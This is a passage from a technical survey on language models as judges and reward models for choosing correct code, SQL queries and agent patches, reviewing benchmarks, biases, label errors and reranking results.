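| A | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 100% | 0.51 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 50% | 0.70 | 30% | 30% |

B has a higher AUROC than A and makes fewer than half as many mistakes when accepting or rejecting programs, but it is useless for reranking, where A is perfect. Accept/reject decisions also depend on the threshold. Halving all of B's scores would leave its AUROC at 0.70, but B would then reject every program at the same threshold.

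### Choosing the correct program from a pair

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs built from contest problems in LiveCodeBench. For 2,103 of them, strong models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers ran LiveCodeBench's tests on the solutions. Each pair has one solution that passed every test and one that failed at least one. Another 2,409 pairs contain two attempted repairs of a faulty program, and the discriminator also receives that program and its error message. The last 840 pairs contain two tests, each an input with an expected output, and only one of the expected outputs is right.

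The researchers gave these pairs to 26 models, which could not run any code. The usual prompt told the model to write its own answer first and then compare the two candidates with it. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and chance is 50%. Some of the results:

| Discriminator | Solutions | Repairs | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
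| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge and AceCodeRM-7B the least. The clearest divide was between reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer, and the other models, which all averaged below 60%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat Self-Taught-70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta trained to judge answers. AceCodeRM-7B's developers trained it on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs, but it still did worse than chance at judging repairs. The reasoning models are also mostly newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

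Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. Averaged over twelve discriminators, it was 79% on solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One reason may be that a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes. Another is that a problem yields a pair only if the generator sometimes fails it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fails mostly on harder problems.

These results are for single pairs, but a reranker has to get several comparisons right at once. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested discriminators on five solutions per problem, giving credit only if the discriminator preferred a correct solution to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions and in 42% when judging its own.

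Having the model score each program separately from 1 to 5 worked worse than showing it both at once, mainly because the five-point scale was too coarse and about half of the pairs tied. Qwen3-14B scored the correct solution higher in 45.5% of pairs and the wrong one higher in only 7.6%. If a coin toss settled the ties, the model would be right 69% of the time, not far below the 72% it reached when it saw both programs. Scores taken from the probability of "Yes" rarely tie, so this result is not a good argument against that method.

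### Order, tone and reputation

In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the order of the two programs being compared changed some models' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever program came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used the same pairs to test other irrelevant influences. They left the programs alone and added a short note to the prompt, always in favour of the first program or at least drawing attention to it. One note described the first assistant's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant. Others called the first program a refined revision, or attributed it to a well-known model. Two small open models judged the pairs with the correct program in either position. For pairs of solutions, the note about tone had this effect:

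| Discriminator | Note | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |

With the note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the first program almost regardless of what the program contained. But it was barely better than chance without the note, so it had little accuracy to lose. The note moved Qwen3-4B's preference by about nine points in each direction and left its average unchanged.

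Asking twice with the order swapped can cancel a preference for a position, but not the effect of a note about one of the programs, because the note stays with the program. In a correction loop, for example, one candidate really is the revised version. The note "refined revision" raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 76.7% when the revision was the correct program and lowered it to 65.5% when it was the wrong one. A discriminator that compares old and new versions probably should not be told which is which.

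Zhao and colleagues saw large shifts in a GPT model too. On pairs of tests, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.0% when a note described the first answer, which was correct, as having rich formatting and engaging trivia. They tested GPT only with the correct answer first, so it isn't clear whether the note shifted its preference or made it worse at telling the answers apart.

Verdicts vary even when the prompt is identical. Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict on 84% of the pairs of solutions, 91% of the repairs and 71% of the tests, compared with the 50% agreement expected from two coin tosses.

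### Verdicts on single programs

In a correction loop, the model usually judges one program at a time to decide whether to stop. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgment on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. Eight models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. All eight models then judged each one as correct or wrong. GPT-4-turbo was the best at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but it still did poorly. It accepted 50% of the wrong Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. These error rates give a discrimination accuracy of 61% for Java and about 56% for Python, using the formula for two samples.

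The researchers read a sample of the mistakes made by all eight models. In 37% of the false acceptances, the model simply overlooked a bug, and another 27% came from ambiguous requirements. A third of the false rejections were hallucinations, such as a complaint about a statement that wasn't in the program. In another test, the researchers made harmless edits to functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java methods and 36% of the Python functions.

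These models are now old. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, still found frequent false rejections with five models, including GPT-4o, and more of them when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models, among them GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the same programs, labels and scoring, the results were:

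| | False rejections, verdict only | False rejections, with explanation and fix | False acceptances, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% |
| Six newer models | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% |

Many of the remaining errors were in the labels. After Farrag removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests and added Java versions of some tasks, the six models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. False rejections ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Asking for an explanation and a fix still made the models stricter, by 5.4 points on average. Showing them what the program returned on the examples in the task description reduced that increase by 1.5 points.

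A false acceptance rate of 1% would nearly remove the limit on what reranking and repair can achieve. But *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), from the same month, reports a very different rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from GitHub projects, each to be resolved by writing a patch. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. The models could read the repository and run their own tests. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, nearly all because they failed SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests.

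| Model | Effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | high | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | high | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | high | 51% | 11% |

Both studies used Haiku 5.5, so model strength can't explain the gap. The studies used different kinds of wrong programs. Farrag's were short functions, mostly with a planted bug, and each either failed its tests or ran out of time. Shen and colleagues chose patches whose faults a set of tests had already missed.

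Farrag's data show the same pattern. He later found defects in 79 programs that his label check had passed as correct. By subtraction, the six models had rejected only about 40% of these when asked for a verdict alone. However, 29 of the 79 fail only at numeric limits, such as integers too large for Java to store. A discriminator's false acceptance rate therefore depends partly on which programs it judges. If a system runs tests first and gives a language model only the programs that pass, the incorrect ones that remain are the hardest to catch, and one should expect a false acceptance rate well above 1%.

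More effort improved the judgments in the Claude study, but remembering the official fixes may have made them less accurate. Given only the text of the issues, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the new lines in the official fixes, so it had probably seen many of them in training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review relied on a remembered fix, compared with 46% otherwise. Shen and colleagues point out that harder patches could also explain this difference.

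### Judging SQL queries

For SQL, Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared language models with cheaper signs that a query is right. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and he scored the one that occurred most often. It was correct for 45.1% of the questions. The AUROC of each signal was:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
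| Agreement of results among the samples | 0.613 |
| The generator's own log-probability | 0.669 |
| Agreement of query text among the samples | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as discriminator | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as discriminator | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as discriminator | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

Agreement among samples fails when the generator makes the same mistake every time, but a discriminator that reads the query can still detect an error such as a wrong ratio. On questions that need arithmetic, where the generator was right only 28% of the time, GPT-4o scored 0.813, compared with 0.716 for agreement of query text. On queries that group rows, GPT-4o scored lower than agreement (0.609 against 0.651).

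The scores of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of only 0.43, and a logistic regression that combined them beat GPT-4o alone by 0.052 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.073). Richardson attributes the gain to models from different providers making different errors. However, he doesn't report a combination of two models from the same provider, so some of the gain may come from averaging any two discriminators. The combined score was also well calibrated. Its probabilities differed from the true share of correct queries by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for GPT-4o's raw probabilities, which would make the raw probabilities very unreliable for a loop that stops at a fixed probability.

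These figures have a serious limitation for reranking because Richardson scored only one query per question, so his AUROC compares only queries for different questions. Discriminator B from the invented example would do well on such a test. The value of 0.82 shows that the combined score can help decide which answers to trust, but gives little evidence of whether it can help choose between two candidates for the same question.

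### Databases the discriminator has not seen

Richardson also trained discriminators on 6,400 labelled queries. On new questions about the same databases, they reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, as good as GPT-4o or slightly better, and one of them needs no call to a language model. To test them on unfamiliar databases, he left out each of the eight databases in turn and trained on the other seven. The average AUROC on the database left out fell to between 0.66 and 0.67.

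GPT-4o, without any training for the task, had an AUROC of 0.710 when averaged over databases and 0.770 when all the questions were pooled. The fair comparison on new databases is therefore between the trained models' 0.66 and GPT-4o's 0.71, a smaller gap than the headline figures suggest. Some of the trained models' apparent drop may also come from the change in averaging, because telling easy databases from hard ones can raise the pooled AUROC but not the AUROC within a database.

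Several attempts to close the gap failed. A model with 7 billion parameters transferred no better than one with 1.5 billion (0.662 and 0.659). Adding 20 databases from Spider raised the figure only to 0.682. Training on a strong model's written reasoning as well as its verdicts lowered the figure from 0.653 to 0.564. Richardson suspects that the trained models learn regularities of particular databases. That may be acceptable for a company that always queries the same database and has labelled examples.

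### Weaker discriminators and self-judgement

When GPT-4o-mini judged queries by GPT-4.1-mini, a better generator, its AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.677. Richardson concludes that a discriminator should be at least as strong as the generator, but the evidence for a strict rule is thin. Agreement among samples also became less informative with the better generator (0.675 to 0.641), so its mistakes were harder to detect by either method. In CodeJudgeBench, Qwen3-8B identified the correct solution in 60% of the pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Any accuracy above 50% gives some gain under the two-sample formula, so a weak discriminator can still be worth using, but the gain will be small.

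It is harder to tell whether a model overlooks its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java methods more than those of the other seven models, but the effect size was negligible. They also found that all eight models underrated code written by people. That comparison is unfair because the human-written functions were all correct, so the models could underrate them but not overrate them.

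CodeJudgeBench gives mixed evidence on whether models are worse at judging their own programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average judge by 11 points on both its own solutions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1 point below average on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions and 6 points below on its own, as would be expected if it overlooked the same mistakes when judging that it made when writing. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, telling a model that the first program in a pair came from its own family had almost no effect on its judgements. If self-judgement does reduce accuracy, the more likely cause is that the model misreads the task in the same way twice. None of these studies separates that effect from the ordinary difficulty of the task.

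In a small test of self-correction in Richardson's study, GPT-4o-mini reviewed each of its queries once, revised it if it judged a change necessary, and stated its confidence in the result. Accuracy rose from 0.451 to 0.468, a net gain of about 14 questions out of 800. The model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 99% of the final queries, but more than half of those were wrong. Its confidence separated correct from incorrect queries with an AUROC of 0.637, compared with 0.724 when the same model was asked only for a verdict on the original queries.

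### Errors in the labels

All these figures treat a disagreement with the label as the discriminator's mistake. Suppose that a share $u$ of the programs labelled correct are really wrong, that a share $v$ of those labelled wrong are really correct, and that these errors are unrelated to the discriminator's scores. If one program in a comparison has a false label, the discriminator is really comparing two correct or two wrong programs, and the result is a coin toss. If both have false labels, the result is reversed. On average this gives

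$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1-u-v)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

With $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.2$, a discriminator whose true AUROC is 0.90 would score 0.78, and a perfect one would score 0.85. GPT-4o and Claude scored about 0.77 on BIRD, so their true AUROC could be considerably higher.

The sizes of $u$ and $v$ on BIRD are unknown. Jin and Zhu found faults in 52.8% of the questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, and an earlier audit had put the figure at 32%. The 52.8% figure doesn't give $u$ or $v$, because it includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong reference queries, and a faulty reference query can still return the right rows. Jin and Zhu also found faults in 62.8% of the 121 questions with a public reference query in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder SQL benchmark. In one of these, the annotator had swapped latitude and longitude.

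The audit relied partly on a discriminator, OpenAI's o3 model, which investigated each reference query by running its own queries for up to 30 rounds and then wrote a report. SQL experts confirmed 83% of the faults it reported in BIRD and 89% in Spider 2.0-Snow. Label errors can also inflate a discriminator's measured accuracy. If it interprets "grades 1 through 12" as including kindergarten, as one BIRD annotator did, the benchmark counts its mistake as correct.

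For general code, the labels come from tests, which miss some errors. *CodeJudgeBench* uses LiveCodeBench's tests. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a website with its own tests for the same problems. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones failed. If 20% of the "correct" programs in a set of pairs are wrong, both programs in those pairs are wrong, so a perfect discriminator would have to guess and would score about 90% overall.

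Some tests check almost nothing. Crupi and colleagues had to drop 26 Java problems from their benchmark because their tests passed a function that was empty or returned a fixed value. In the data that Jin and Chen released, the code for MBPP defined its tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The same data repeat reference programs across pairs, and eight faulty ones account for 46 of the 533 MBPP pairs. A discriminator that correctly rejects one of these faulty programs can be marked wrong several times.

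SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness. It checks a patch by running only the test files that the official fix changed, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that a patch may break something those files don't cover. The SWE-ABS tests reject about 20% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents. But stricter tests may also reject correct patches, because they may require details of the official fix that the issue doesn't. A model that compared the issues with the failing tests judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches counted as wrong. For 32 it did not, so some of the acceptances counted against the Claude models may have been right.

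Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. With the new labels, Opus 5.5's false acceptance rate at medium effort fell from 55% to 47%. The researchers warn against rechecking only the cases where the discriminator disagrees with the label, since corrections can then only raise its measured accuracy. Farrag's later checks, which brought false rejections down from 10.6% to 3.7%, are open to this objection because they concentrated on programs that at least one model had rejected. A defective program that all six models accepted could remain labelled correct, and each acceptance of it would count as a right answer.

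## Training a discriminator and letting it choose from a fixed pool

The most direct way to test a discriminator for reranking is to have it choose from a fixed pool of programs. Researchers sample one pool per problem, give it to every selection method, and count how often each method returns a correct program. Because every method has the same candidates, any difference in results comes from the selection. In many of these trials, the discriminator is an outcome reward model, a language model trained on finished programs labelled correct or wrong.

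### The training recipe

The labels are cheap if the training questions come with reference answers. Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, give the recipe behind GradeSQL:

1. Take a benchmark's training questions, each with its schema and reference query. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 9,411 questions from BIRD and 8,960 from Spider.
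2. Have a generator write 32 queries for each question, sampling at random so that the attempts differ. They used OmniSQL-7B, an open model for SQL with 7 billion parameters.
3. Run every query. Label it "Yes" if it returns the same result as the reference query and "No" if it returns something else. Discard it if it fails to run.
4. Put the schema, the question and the query in a prompt, and fine-tune a language model to continue the prompt with the right label.

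At selection time, the score is again the probability of "Yes". The discriminator's input doesn't include query results, so no query has to be executed at this stage.

For BIRD, this produced 82,640 labelled queries, 59% of them correct. That is only about nine per question, presumably because many of the 32 samples were identical. The labels share the weaknesses of execution accuracy, so the discriminator also learns from queries that match the reference result by chance and from any errors in BIRD's reference queries.

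Tritto and colleagues also made a smaller set of 30,686 BIRD queries, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones for each question. It leaves out questions whose candidates were all correct or all wrong, so a discriminator can't do well on it by learning which questions are easy. Reranking needs comparisons within a question, but balancing the data this way made little difference. Of seven models trained on each set, five did slightly worse on BIRD with the balanced set and two did slightly better, all by less than one point. The balanced set did cut the training data by more than half.

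### Bertrand-DR and LEVER

Training a discriminator to choose among candidate queries predates today's large models. *Bertrand-DR* (Kelkar, Relan and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned BERT, a small early language model, to predict whether a SQL query was the reference query for a question. The discriminator read only the question and the query, and adding the database schema made it perform worse. The candidates came from beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial queries at each step. The evaluation compared the structure of the chosen query with that of the reference, not the results of running them.

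On Spider's development questions, the discriminator raised the accuracy of the GNN generator from 51.3% to 57.9%. Coverage was 62.3%, so the discriminator achieved 60% of the possible gain. With another generator, EditSQL, accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 58.5%, although coverage was 78.7%. The researchers attributed the small gain to the training data, which their hardware had limited to 10 candidates per question instead of 40.

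They also found that the discriminator sometimes pushed a correct query out of first place, so they let a candidate move up only if its score beat that of the candidate above it by a margin tuned for each generator. The best margin was 0.10 for GNN and 0.68 for EditSQL. Scores ran from 0 to 1, so the discriminator overruled EditSQL only when the two scores were far apart. The generator's ranking evidently contained information that the discriminator lacked.

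Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, built that information into the score. Their discriminator reads the question, the program and the result of running it, and outputs the probability that the program is correct. LEVER multiplies this by the probability that the generator gave the program, and then adds up the products of all programs that return the same result:

$$R(\hat{y}) = \sum_{y \in S,\; E(y) = E(\hat{y})} P_{\text{gen}}(y)\, P_{\text{disc}}(\text{correct} \mid y, E(y)),$$

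where $S$ is the set of distinct programs in the pool and $E(y)$ is the result of running $y$. The paper illustrates this with the question of how many students are between 20 and 30 years old:

| Query | Result | Generator | Discriminator | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the students' names | a list of names | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Counts the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Counts the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
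| Uses a column that doesn't exist | error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The generator alone would return the list of names. LEVER gives the result 5 a total score of 0.35 and returns one of the two counting queries.

The generator in the main experiments was a version of Codex, and the discriminators were about 0.5% of its size. On Spider, LEVER reached 81.9%, compared with 75.3% for greedy generation and 77.3% for a simple rule that discards failing programs and takes the most probable of the rest. On the MBPP test problems, the figures were 68.9%, 62.0% and 60.2%, in the same order. Codex did worse than the simple rule when Ni and colleagues prompted it to judge its own programs, with a few worked examples and no training.

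Removing the execution results from the discriminator's input lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on Spider and 5.6 on MBPP. GradeSQL's discriminators aren't given execution results, so adding them may be an easy way to improve accuracy. Adding up the products of programs with the same result helped for Python but hardly for SQL. With two weaker generators, it lowered accuracy on Spider by 0.6 points, probably because wrong queries often return the same trivial result, such as 0 or an empty table, and the sum of their products can exceed that of the correct result.

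The discriminators were good at finding obvious mistakes. But reranking depends on how well they order the programs they score highest, and among those programs a higher score was a poor guide to correctness on three of the four benchmarks tested. The generator's probability was usually more informative for these programs, and multiplying it by the discriminator's score worked best on all four benchmarks.

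### How much GradeSQL gains

GradeSQL uses larger discriminators than LEVER and drops the generator's probability from the score. Tritto and colleagues compared it with two methods that need no training. Majority vote groups the queries by result and returns one from the largest group. The other method is the execution heuristic described earlier. On the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, with OmniSQL-7B as both the generator and the starting point for the discriminator, the results were:

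| Pool size | Execution heuristic | Majority vote | Trained discriminator | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.89% | 63.89% | 63.89% | 63.89% |
| 2 | 64.86% | 64.41% | 66.04% | 68.84% |
| 4 | 65.32% | 65.32% | 67.34% | 72.82% |
| 8 | 65.71% | 66.95% | 68.51% | 76.14% |
| 16 | 65.91% | 66.95% | 68.77% | 78.49% |
| 32 | 66.04% | 66.95% | 68.90% | 80.57% |

With 32 candidates, a perfect discriminator would have scored 16.7 points higher than a single sample. The trained discriminator gained 5.0 points, or 30% of that, compared with 18% for majority vote and 13% for the execution heuristic. Without a discriminator or sampling, a user would get greedy generation, which scored 64.41%, so the practical gain from training a discriminator and sampling candidates is 4.5 points.

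Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. Going from 8 to 32 candidates raised coverage by 4.4 points but the discriminator's accuracy by only 0.4. Accuracy didn't fall, though it can when a larger pool includes a few wrong programs with extreme scores.

The row for two candidates gives a rough estimate of discrimination accuracy, $a$. By the two-sample formula, coverage exceeds single-sample accuracy by the average of $p(1-p)$, here 4.95 points, and the discriminator's gain is this average times $2a-1$. A gain of 2.15 points implies that $a$ is about 0.72. The estimate is loose, because majority vote also gained half a point, even though it can do little more than guess between two candidates. But an accuracy near 0.7 would explain why the discriminator so often fails to choose a correct query when the pool contains one. When only a few queries in a pool of 32 are correct,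 a discriminator that gets three in ten comparisons wrong will usually rank a wrong query first.

To check that the gains weren't due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two methods answers correctly. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several comparisons. The gains on BIRD and on Spider's 2,147 test questions remained significant. On the Spider test questions, the discriminator raised accuracy from 84.02% to 87.47%, compared with 85.47% for majority vote and coverage of 93.29%. On Spider's 1,034 development questions, it raised accuracy from 82.40% to 84.53%, but this gain was no longer significant after the correction.

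These tests appear to compare each method with a single sample, not the discriminator with majority vote, where the gap is smaller. On BIRD, the discriminator answered 30 more questions correctly than the vote did. That lead would be significant at the usual 5% level, before any statistical correction, if fewer than about 230 questions were answered correctly by only one of the two methods, which seems likely. But the paper's headline figure of 68.90% is the best result from 14 discriminators (seven models, each trained on two sets) on the same questions that serve as the final test, and a significance test doesn't remove that advantage. The 14 average 67.9%, about one point above majority vote, and the smallest Granite model scored below the vote with both training sets.

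Larger discriminators didn't help much. With the same pools from OmniSQL-7B, a 14-billion-parameter discriminator reached 69.23% on BIRD and a 32-billion one reached 68.19%, less than the 7-billion one. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 68.12% when trained on the full set. The training objective mattered more. The 7-billion model reached only 66.95%, the same as majority vote, when it was trained as an ordinary two-class classifier instead of to predict the next word.

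The gains are modest, but BIRD's development databases aren't in its training set, so at least some of what these discriminators learn carries over to unfamiliar databases. Richardson's trained discriminators lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar databases.

### Majority vote as a rival

Majority vote is a strong alternative because it requires only running the queries, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 32 queries for the customer question contain the OR mistake and the other 12 correctly use INTERSECT. The vote returns an OR query, and a larger pool only makes this more certain, whereas a discriminator can pick one of the 12 correct queries.

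Voting didn't help on BIRD when Tritto and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter version of OmniSQL as the generator. Voting on its 32 samples gave 63.95%, compared with 64.02% for a single sample and 69.30% for the 7-billion-parameter discriminator. On the Spider test set, voting added 1.8 points for the same generator, so a larger generator doesn't always make voting useless.

He, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *STaR-SQL*, report a much larger advantage for the discriminator over majority vote. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before each query. They sampled eight solutions for each of 7,000 Spider training questions, used the correct ones to train the generator further, and used both correct and wrong ones to train the discriminator. The discriminator therefore needs no extra sampling for its training, and it learns from the kinds of mistakes this generator makes.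 On Spider's development questions, a single sample scored 75.0%, majority vote 78.8%, and the discriminator 86.6% with 16 samples.

The gain of 11.6 points is more than five times GradeSQL's on the same questions, partly because the generator was weaker and left more room for improvement. The discriminator is also given the reasoning along with the query, which may make a misreading of the question easier to spot. But He and colleagues ran training rounds until accuracy stopped improving and reported the best result, with no separate test set, so 86.6% is probably somewhat too high.

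Another reason for doubt is that the discriminator's lead over majority vote shrinks from 7.8 points to 0.8 (72.5% against 71.7%) on the second measure, exact match. Exact match compares a query with the reference clause by clause and ignores literal values such as names and numbers. Some of the lead could come from better choices of values, which exact match doesn't check, or from correct queries written differently from the reference. It could also come from wrong queries that happen to return the right rows, since the discriminator was trained on labels that count these as correct.

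A system can combine voting and judging. Agentar-Scale-SQL groups candidates by result to remove duplicates, then uses pairwise comparisons so that the largest group doesn't win automatically. R³-SQL's trained rankers helped it score higher on BIRD than GradeSQL, which scored 68.90%, but R³-SQL also had a stronger generator, so its score doesn't measure selection alone.

### Choosing among Python programs

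Users who ask for general code often supply a description but no inputs, so there are no results to vote on. A discriminator that only reads programs avoids this problem. *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh, 2025) trained one on pairs of correct and wrong solutions from programming contests. The discriminator chose among ten programs for each problem in HumanEval translated into eight languages. With a generator and a discriminator of 6.7 billion parameters each, average accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 66.1% for the generator alone and 69.2% for a 33-billion-parameter generator.

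The same researchers tried to reduce the errors that harm reranking most, which are wrong programs that the discriminator scores highly. They trained a new generator to write programs that would score well, ran them against tests, and added the high-scoring wrong ones to the discriminator's training data. A second round of training with these examples left the average almost unchanged at 69.7%, and another version that also used the model's own new solutions reached 70.9%. On MBPP, their method scored 69.9%, against 69.4% for their reproduction of LEVER. The difference is too small to matter, but their method, unlike LEVER, does not need to run the candidate programs.

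Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TIPCODER*, held one trained discriminator fixed and varied the pool size. The discriminator was AceCodeRM-32B, a larger relative of the model that did little better than chance on CodeJudgeBench. With programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the results were:

| Pool size | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 64.5% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 70.4% | 36.3% |
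| 4 | 83.5% | 73.1% | 42.5% |
| 8 | 84.2% | 73.5% | 44.6% |
| 16 | 84.2% | 74.6% | 46.1% |

On BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calls to many software libraries, adding a second candidate lowered accuracy by more than five points, and the same happened with three other generators. Yet 16 candidates gave the best result, which should not happen if the discriminator were simply worse than chance on these tasks. The more likely explanation is that the single program came from greedy generation, or something close to it, while the larger pools came from random sampling, which produces worse programs on average. The discriminator then has to make up this loss before reranking improves on the single program. A reported gain over a single *random* sample can therefore overstate the benefit of reranking for someone who would otherwise use greedy generation.

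On MBPP+, the ten-point gain with 16 candidates is large for a discriminator that never runs the code. On HumanEval+, all the benefit came from adding the second candidate, and the later decline is only two or three problems out of 164.

### Patches written by software agents

A software agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it judges the task complete. A candidate is a whole patch or the agent's trajectory, the record of every step it took. Each candidate can take far more compute to generate than a short SQL query, so pools tend to be small and good selection matters more.

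Most of the evidence comes from *SWE-bench Verified*. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) divides the discriminators into two kinds. Execution-based discriminators run code, usually unit tests written by people or language models. Execution-free ones only read the patch or the trajectory. Running code bases the judgement on what the patch does, but someone has to set up a working copy of each project, and the tests may be poor. Reading takes fewer resources, but style can sway the judgement.

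Neither tests nor a model that reads the agent's trajectory is enough alone to choose between patches. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), tests can't separate two patches that pass the same number of them, and tests written by a language model are often unreliable. A model that reads the trajectory gives a continuous score and rarely produces ties. But *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that such a model can give more weight to the agent's stated thoughts than to the patch itself, so a wrong fix may get a high score if the agent explains it confidently.

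In *R2E-Gym*, both kinds of discriminator levelled off near 43% on SWE-bench Verified as the number of attempts grew. Combining them reached 51% with 26 attempts. The combined method considers only the top-ranked patches, scores them by the tests, and breaks ties with the reading model's score. It does better because the two discriminators make different errors.

A newer approach has the discriminator predict what the tests would show. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model writes a structured test report for each patch without running anything. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier discriminators that also read patches without running them, but output only a score, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. One was less than half the size, but the other also had 32 billion parameters, so size doesn't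 explain the gap. The new discriminator may have had an advantage in training, since the generator came from the same project.

This result weakens the case that a discriminator must run code to choose well between patches, but it isn't conclusive because the comparison was with other discriminators that read code without running it. A discriminator that selects well may still be unsuitable for other uses. *SWE-RM* argues that accuracy on single trajectories and calibration matter just as much as selection.

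Judging also costs money. *LatentSift* (2026) describes how CodeMonkeys generates tests and then runs a model-based selector, while SWE-Search uses a language model to estimate the value of every node in its search. For long trajectories, these costs can be a sizeable part of the total.

### Finer scores from a model without special training

Strong general models may not need the training step. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use Gemini 2.5 Flash as it is and change how they extract a score from it. The model reads two trajectories for the same task and rates each for correctness on a 20-point scale. The usual approach takes the most likely rating. Theirs averages over the probabilities of all the ratings, over $K$ repeated judgements, and over $C$ separate criteria:

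$$\text{score}(\tau) = \operatorname{mean}_{c,\,k}\Bigl[\,\sum_{g=1}^{20} g \cdot P_{c,k}(\text{rating } g \mid \tau)\Bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory and $P_{c,k}$ gives the model's probabilities for the 20 ratings in the $k$-th judgement on criterion $c$. Suppose the model gives one trajectory a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, and another 90% and 10%. The most likely rating is 15 for both, a tie. The averages are 15.4 and 15.1.

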